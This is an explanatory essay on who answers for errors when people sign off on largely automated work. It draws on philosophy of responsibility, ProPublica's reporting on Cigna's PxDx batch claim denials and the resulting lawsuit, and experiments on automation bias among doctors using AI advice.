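# Responsibility gaps when humans sign off on mostly automated AI work

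## What it takes to answer for work done by a machine

In medicine, law, software and insurance, AI systems now do much of the work and a person signs off on it. A sign-off is a signature, click or other formal act that adopts a machine's output or lets it take effect. Institutions ask for sign-off so that someone will catch the machine's errors and answer for those that get through. But the person signing often lacks the time, information, skill or authority to find and stop errors, which makes the oversight nominal. Nominal oversight can leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to answer although nobody involved meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

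A person can be responsible for an act under one description and not under another, as Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They invented a human resources manager, Herbert, who has to fill a management post. Suppose that a hiring system ranks the applicants for him and recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. Herbert's screen shows the ranking without reasons, so he cannot see that April's race and gender weighed heavily in it, perhaps through a stand-in such as her postcode or her old university. He clicks to confirm. He has certainly rejected April's application, but he may be responsible for the rejection without being responsible for the discrimination.

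### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for an action: the person must have acted freely enough and must have known enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill and throws Mary to the ground, breaking her arm. To deserve blame for her injury, John seemingly has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow, and what else he could do instead, though some philosophers deny the last requirement. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, but on most views he loses it if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he never read the warning sign above the button. Philosophers also disagree about whether John must actually have the relevant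 facts in mind or need only have been able to learn them. This disagreement matters a good deal for a reviewer who could have checked a machine's work and did not.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) applies these conditions to people who supervise AI. Under its account, overseers are effective only if they have the power to change what the system does or causes, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The paper defines moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions. So if a reviewer means well and the oversight still cannot work, at least one of those three is missing, and the reviewer is not morally responsible for the errors that get through. An employer who relies on nominal oversight therefore cannot consistently hold that a willing reviewer was in no position to stop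 an error and that the reviewer deserves the blame for it. The account is deliberately vague about how much knowledge and power is "enough", since different jobs need different amounts, so it settles clear cases better than borderline ones.

Control can fail in ways that an organisation chart does not show. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the workplace disregards by default. An override that is available for only a split second is little better. They do not count options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, as pseudo-options. A reviewer who may reject the machine's output, but must then write a report or fall behind a quota, therefore still has control. The added burden matters in practice, because they expect that some people will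 let a bad output stand if overriding it means justifying themselves in writing. They do not say how heavy the burden can become before the option stops being real.

Herbert can reject the recommendation, but he doesn't know that he should, because nothing on his screen indicates it. Baum and colleagues conclude that a human who decides on a machine's advice needs an explanation of that advice, ideally one that gives reasons he can weigh against his own. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* likewise holds that recruiters who could not know of a hidden bias are not responsible for acting on it. An explanation is of limited use to someone who cannot judge its quality, and Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, adds that the person must be familiar enough with how the particular system works.

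Overseers appear to notice when these conditions are missing. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are perceptions, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own part. But the result fits the warning in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

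### Blame, explanation and payment

"Who is responsible?" can mean three different things, and much confusion over AI comes from mixing them up. It can mean who deserves blame, so that resentment or reproach would be fitting. It can also mean who owes an explanation for what happened, or who is liable, with a legal duty to pay or to take punishment. Causing the harm is different from all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may still be blameless.

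Baum and colleagues use "accountability" for blame that is fitting, while Sterz and colleagues use it for an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, so it is safer to describe the intended meaning in plain words.

It seems unfair to blame Herbert for the discrimination if he could not have detected it. April can reasonably ask him for an explanation, but he can only tell her that the system ranked her last, not why. Liability does not have to depend on whether he is to blame or can explain the ranking. Under strict liability, a person pays for a harm even without being at fault. Baum and colleagues mention the rule that makes a car's registered keeper liable for damage from its operation. A legislature could adopt a similar rule for hiring software.

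Baum and colleagues think April would still lack something. They compare her with a woman harmed by a natural disaster, who has nobody to resent. But people built, bought and used the system that harmed April, and it seems that one of them should have to own up and apologise. They also make the practical argument that the prospect of blame makes decision-makers diligent. They concede that the point about justice is debatable, and that a person who can explain the decision and regret it might give April much of what she wants.

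### The gap, and the person who fills it

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for what it does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which passes control from maker to user. The arrangement fails when the machine learns. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this, since the elevator had changed its own settings after installation. In such cases, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal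 responsibility together, so the gap covers both blame and payment. When the two are considered separately, the gap in payment looks much easier to close.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. In a footnote, he considers what he calls the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume the responsibility. He immediately dismisses it because the program was meant for places with no senior pathologist, and because nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert.

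Institutions have since widely adopted the trivial solution of using AI where experts are available and having an expert sign off. Unlike in the situation Matthias described, a named person, usually with a professional title, has formally accepted the output. But that expert may lack the time or information needed to apply their expertise. Philosophers disagree about whether a responsibility gap remains once somebody has signed.

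Baum and colleagues see an advantage in having a human make the final decision. When many people have built, sold and deployed a system, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for a harm, but the person who made the final decision is at least easy to identify as a candidate. (They add that the candidate must also meet the knowledge condition.) This ease worries the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how a human can take the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

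One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, yet it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the blame stopped with them, when others had designed the control room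 and plant managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters.

Elish does not think that blame always lands on the nearest person. After the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The accidents had taken nearly two years to become public, by which time investigators had traced the fault to software. Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press, so it shows how the nearest person can be blamed but gives little indication of how often this happens or what courts decide. One of her smaller examples closely resembles sign-off as institutions now use it. In 2015 the carmaker Tesla proposed that before a self-driving car changed lanes, the driver should "sign off" by clicking on a turn signal.

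### Why errors get past a reviewer

A reviewer who has a working override and a readable screen can still miss what the screen shows. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

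When a system is nearly always right, it is rational for reviewers to spend their attention elsewhere, so laziness explains only a small part of their inattention. A long run without trouble then produces what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A more reliable system can therefore make people worse at reviewing its work. The order of work also matters, because a judge who sees a high risk score before reading a defendant's file tends to notice whatever in the file agrees with the score. Sterz and colleagues discuss having people reach their own view before seeing the machine's answer, which may well help but takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

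Time is the other half of the problem, and here simple arithmetic goes a long way:

errors released = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer finds and stops; researchers have measured it for doctors and for users of coding tools. In an invented example, a reviewer receives 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 24 drafts and signs the other 176 without a proper check. If 5 per cent of drafts contain a serious error and a proper check always finds it, checking 24 drafts at random catches an average of 1.2 of the day's 10 errors, a catch rate of 12 per cent. Skimming all 200 would do better only if a 2.4-minute skim caught more than 12 per cent of the errors. Properly checking all 200 would take 4,000 minutes,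 more than eight reviewers could do in a day.

A more accurate machine does not necessarily improve matters. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent but the volume rises to 2,000 drafts a day because drafts have become easy to produce, there are 20 errors a day. The reviewer still checks 24 drafts, catches 0.24 errors on average and releases about 19.8, more than twice as many as before. The reviewer also finds a mistake only about once every four working days, the kind of uneventful record that breeds carelessness.

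The reviewer would catch more errors by reading the drafts most likely to contain them. If a screening tool could put half of the original 10 errors among the 24 drafts the reviewer reads, only 5 would get through. But the reviewer would then be relying on a second machine, the screening tool, for the other 176 drafts.

### Unchecked and uncheckable work

The signer left those 176 drafts unchecked, despite having the skill and information to find an error in any of them. Herbert, by contrast, could not have checked his ranking, because the bias would not have been visible to him however long he studied it. Matthias drew a similar line in 2004, writing that human supervision of a machine can be impossible "in principle or for economic reasons". His examples were machines that have information the operator lacks, and machines that work too fast and with too many variables for anyone to follow.

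The boundary depends on who signs and how much they have to sign. A senior pathologist can check the cancer program's reading of a slide, but a nurse in a remote clinic probably cannot. Our imaginary reviewer could check any one of the 200 drafts but not all of them, so the reviewer had control over each individual draft, while somebody else may have had control over the day's total. If the reviewer chose the pace, the reviewer is largely responsible for the missing checks. If an employer set it, the employer in effect decided that 176 drafts would go out unread, and could have worked that out beforehand with the same arithmetic.

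Baum and colleagues hope the prospect of blame will make people diligent, but its effect also differs between the two kinds. A reviewer who expects blame might read more drafts, or refuse to sign the rest. Herbert still could not see a bias that his screen does not show, though he might demand reasons before he clicks.

Someone who signs unchecked work knows that nobody checked it. If the form reads "I have reviewed this document", signing it unread is a false statement, made knowingly and with full control, even if the signer could not have known about the error. Herbert, by contrast, may have read every line on his screen.

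## Cigna: doctors who signed claim denials in batches

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had its doctors sign hundreds of thousands of claim denials that a computer had prepared. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported the practice in March 2023, using internal company records and interviews with former Cigna staff. Patients then sued, and a federal judge had to consider whether signing a batch of denials counts as a doctor making a decision.

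### How PxDx worked

In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna calls these doctors medical directors. Usually, staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it and a medical director reviews it. Former executives said this process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Many routine tests cost about as much, so Cigna used to pay for them without reviewing the claims.

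Dr Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, worked with his team to list which tests and procedures Cigna would accept for which illnesses. The company called the list PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna's system checked each bill against the list and could approve payment automatically if the procedure matched the diagnosis. Otherwise, it marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director, who signed the denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor described the job as "click and submit" and said that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

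Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay in a letter signed by Dr Cheryl Dopke, a medical director. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would be hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna about seven months after the test, and the company paid. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records and still made the wrong decision, but gave a specific reason that an outsider could examine and reject.

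The savings depended on doctors not opening patients' files. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then it had paid for every one of these tests. Cigna added the test after its officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, but would also create "a negative customer experience". The estimated saving was about $135 per denial, so if a proper review had cost even $200, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials saved.

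### A hundred hours of doctors' time

ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Five minutes would be a modest allowance for opening a file and comparing it with the insurer's policy, and the difference in total time is very large:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

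300,000 claims × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours

One doctor could work 100 hours in two and a half weeks. Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors, doing nothing else, to complete 25,000 hours of work in two months.

A few people signed most of the denials. According to an internal spreadsheet, Dopke signed 121,000 in the first two months of 2022, and two colleagues signed more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. Dopke's denials would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace, but more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, at five minutes each. She could presumably have examined any one of those claims properly, but she didn't have time to do so for all of them.

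The 1.2 seconds is an average, so a doctor may not have looked at each claim for that long. Signing a batch of 50 in one minute gives the same figure, and the former doctor's account of signing 50 in ten seconds implies 0.2 seconds each. Automation bias is barely a factor at this speed, because the doctor has no time to look at any evidence.

ProPublica does not report how many of the denials were wrong, which is the most important evidence missing from the case against PxDx. But even a fairly accurate list would produce many errors at this volume. If 95 per cent of the denials were correct, 15,000 would still have been wrong in two months, and batch signatures would have stopped almost none of them. The remaining check was an appeal by the patient, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If wrongly denied patients appealed at that rate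 and won every appeal, 14,250 of the 15,000 wrong denials would still stand.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Its lawyers replied more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. They wrote that Cigna designed PxDx to speed up payment for covered services and to send claims that did not meet its coverage policies to medical directors. They said these doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information on the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. The lawyers said the doctors could work quickly because the policies already reflected the latest peer-reviewed research. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of their own. They added that denial letters gave the reason and explained how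 to appeal, and that medical directors would reverse a denial if someone showed the test had been necessary.

Cigna also says the stakes were low. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary, but said the system was meant to ease payment for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments". According to Cigna, the review came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. The company also says most patients paid nothing extra after a denial, because its contracts mostly stop in-network doctors and clinics from billing patients for the balance.

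Part of this is persuasive. A list carefully drawn up by specialists may handle routine claims better and more consistently than a hurried doctor would. That is a reason to let the list decide, but it does not justify telling patients that a doctor did. Muney, who led the team behind the system, told ProPublica that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse", which is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' account. Even by their account, a doctor could use the codes to confirm that a claim did not match the list, but often could not tell from them why the patient needed the test. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims did not even include the patient's race and gender.

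Cigna also denies that PxDx is AI. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a company statement that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and resembles reviews that the federal agency running Medicare has long used. The company seems to be right about AI, at least as people now use the word, since nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the system learns. It is harder to accept that no algorithm is involved, because the software checks claims against a list. On the Medicare comparison, ProPublica notes that Medicare's automatic checks block wrongly coded claims but do not refuse payment on medical grounds.

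If PxDx is only a list, responsibility is easier to assign than for Matthias's learning machines, because the people who wrote Cigna's list could know exactly which claims it would reject. For the nerve test, they estimated in advance how many it would reject.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) has six named plaintiffs, all members of employers' health plans, who want to represent everyone in the same position. They allege that their policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director" but that PxDx made them instead. They brought two claims under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and one under California's Unfair Competition Law. One ERISA claim is for the unpaid benefits, and the other is for breach of fiduciary duty,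 the duty to run a plan according to its terms and in its members' interests.

On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Cigna argued that doctors used PxDx, so doctors made the decisions. Drozd replied that the plan's wording plainly does not let an algorithm decide just because "a medical director pushes the button", and he therefore allowed the fiduciary claim to proceed.

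The state-law claim rests on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed and competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision. He has not found that they spent 1.2 seconds or that PxDx made the decisions, and both points remain in dispute.

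ERISA overrides most state laws that affect employee health plans, but it exempts laws that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the California rule is one of these, because it stops people from buying cheaper coverage in which someone or something other than a clinician makes the decisions. On this view, a clinician's judgment is part of what the customer pays for.

Cigna also won significant parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. A patient may therefore be able to challenge who refused a claim without yet being able to show that the insurer should have paid it. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, lost their other claims too. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three.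 They offered no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd made a factual finding that their insurance claims had not gone through PxDx.

Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, lost his state-law claim because he sued too late. He says that a denial letter mentioned PxDx in 2016, but that he learned what it was only from ProPublica's article. Cigna has since denied sending that letter. Rentsch's fiduciary claim survived because its time limit can depend on when he actually knew of the breach.

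The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, and the case has since narrowed. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), dated 12 August, leaves two named plaintiffs, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, and only Dababneh still has a claim under state law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by 24 August. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in the two cases are sharing depositions.

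### Would a batch signature satisfy SB 1120?

California tightened its law while the case was running. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025, keeps the rule that only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd applied this rule to Cigna, and an analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists it as existing law. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) quotes the bill's main author, Senator Josh Becker, as saying that insurers nationwide denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2 per cent of them.

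The new part of the law covers software. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and that decisions must draw on the patient's own medical information. The law firm Proskauer (2024) adds that a tool must take account of the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A list of acceptable pairs of codes doesn't take account of either. Arguing that PxDx isn't AI wouldn't help Cigna much, because the California Legislature wrote the law to cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime.

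The kind of batch signature ProPublica describes would almost certainly fail, because the doctor never sees the patient's record. The process Cigna describes comes closer to passing, because the doctor at least checks the claim against a policy, but the doctor still doesn't consider the patient's history. Drozd's reasoning supports the same conclusion, although he was applying the older rule to denials from before 2025.

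Cigna might argue instead that the rule does not cover PxDx, because the rule refers to "requests for authorization" and PxDx dealt with bills for care that patients had already received. Drozd applied the rule to PxDx anyway. Another law firm, Fenwick, says in *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* that the amended law appears to cover reviews after treatment.

The case would be harder if a doctor opened each record for ten seconds before signing. The insurer could then say that a licensed doctor had looked at each patient's information. A court would have to decide whether a ten-second look amounts to a decision, much as European courts may have to decide whether a human's involvement was meaningful.

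### Who set the volume and who paid

Cigna's management set the volume of cases, and Muney's team wrote the list. A former official who helped conceive the programme said they thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" but the legal department approved it. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Muney said that reviewing every denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

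The medical directors knew they were signing denials without opening the files, even if they did not know which denials were wrong. It is less clear how free they were to refuse. ProPublica does not report what happened to a doctor who worked slowly or sent claims back, and the three doctors it named did not respond to its attempts to reach them.

The press published those doctors' names, but the plaintiffs sued only the company, so the doctors have not become a moral crumple zone, at least in court. Cigna has used the signatures mainly as a legal defence, arguing that it kept its promise because a doctor made each decision.

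Muney believes that PxDx has "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" for Cigna, though he gave no financial accounts to support this. He also argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care, which is true of correct denials. When a denial was wrong, the patient paid the bill or spent months appealing. If a contract protected the patient from the bill, the clinic could charge neither the insurer nor the patient and went unpaid for the test.

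## Doctors given wrong advice by AI: the experiments

Cigna's doctors spent too little time on each claim to judge it. In experiments, many doctors followed wrong advice from an AI even though they had the evidence and enough time to examine it.

### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a reliable system breaks down. The team, led from the University of Marburg in Germany, had 48 participants listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told participants that the AI had scored 96 per cent in earlier tests, but they had edited its advice by hand so that it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third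 ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had failed. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked.

The share of recordings that participants classified correctly fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI's answer was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58 per cent of its errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

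Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) did. Average trust in the AI fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

The paper describes all 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who work under supervision. Only 11 were experienced doctors. Schlicker and colleagues report that experience did not affect the results, but a group of 11 is too small to rule out a fairly large difference. The AI also broke down unusually fast. A real fault might affect only some patients, or come and go, which would probably make it harder to notice. But a doctor in a clinic would know more about the patient than sex and age group, and could order another test. Every participant completed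 the four blocks in the same order, so fatigue may explain some of the decline, and the mismatched pictures may have added to it in the last block.

### Answering before the AI does

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their classification. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before a machine's answer can influence them. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to reduce automation bias.

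Across the four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's advice gave the right final answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The gap may be due to chance, since scores varied widely within each group of 24 and the difference is less than two standard errors.

The failure of cognitive forcing narrows down the explanation. Participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but in the last block their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. On balance, they had swapped right answers for wrong ones, even though they had enough skill and information to do better. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest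 that participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right about 80 per cent of recordings, that the AI is right about 96 per cent, as advertised, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 22 of every 100 recordings, and the AI will be right about 19 of those, so the doctor will do better by always deferring. That stops being true when the AI becomes unreliable, and a rise in disagreements is a sign that it has. In the last block, the AI would contradict this doctor on about eight recordings out of ten, up from about two. Participants who answered first could have noticed the change by counting disagreements, but only 8 of those 24 reported a decline, even when asked directly, compared with 10 of the other 24.

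Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may have to share accountability, because they can monitor a whole system while a doctor treats one patient at a time. A hospital can, for example, count disagreements between doctors and the AI across thousands of patients. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a case in which this monitoring came late. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one by one had little chance of discovering how unreliable it was. If a doctor missed a case because the program gave no alert,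 much of the responsibility would seem to belong to the hospital that installed it without an independent evaluation.

### Earlier experiments with planted errors

The Marburg result fits a pattern from earlier work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

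| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 28 of the 40 images, or 70 per cent. The two less experienced groups did worse than that using their own judgment. They followed most of the bad suggestions and rejected some of the good ones.

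The true catch rates may be a little higher than the table shows, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating from the several BI-RADS categories. Sánchez points out that an AI that is wrong 30 per cent of the time is far worse than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

It is also unclear how well experience protects doctors from wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans, and an AI had marked harmless features on some of them as possible aneurysms. For the wrongly marked scans, inexperienced readers gave a verdict of "unremarkable" 63 per cent of the time without the AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers gave that verdict 63 per cent of the time either way.

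An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent when they worked alone but only 39 per cent when they used the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors.

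In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either a human expert or an AI. It misled the doctors about as much under either label.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

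Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the harm in those cases was probably greater than the average gap. Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped, but not enough. They also had no group working without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring it. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

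In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the AI is in each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of something similar. Seventy-two doctors considered six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged the assessments of three language models from different families to produce these ratings.

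The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging, since the warnings helped doctors focus their attention. But the doctors were relying on three more models to decide when to distrust the first, and a mistake that all the models shared could get a green light.

### Where doctors and AI did well together

The best evidence for combining doctors with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the second group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, about nine in ten of the total, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance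 and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the risk score throughout, but they saw the marks only after finishing their own reading. They were instructed to recall any woman in the top 1 per cent of risk for further tests, unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

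Radiologists working with the AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, against 262 among 52,872 women in the other group, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers doctors diagnosed in the two years after a clear screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI group did not do appreciably worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it.

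MASAI covered one country's programme and one AI product, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Still, it was much larger than any of the experiments with planted errors, and it involved real patients.

Language models have helped doctors in some trials too. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 58 doctors in Pakistan worked through written cases after being trained to use such models. Those with access to a model scored 71.4 per cent, and those without scored 42.6 per cent. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had found almost no benefit from GPT-4. Doctors scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. The doctors in Pakistan had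 the advantage of training, but they also scored much lower without a model, so they had more room to improve.

Sánchez reports that in a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI raised the share in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a later study, 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it in the three months after. The study only compared the two periods, so other changes may explain the drop. If AI was the cause, doctors who depend on it may gradually lose the skill they need to check it.

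### Who did which part of the work

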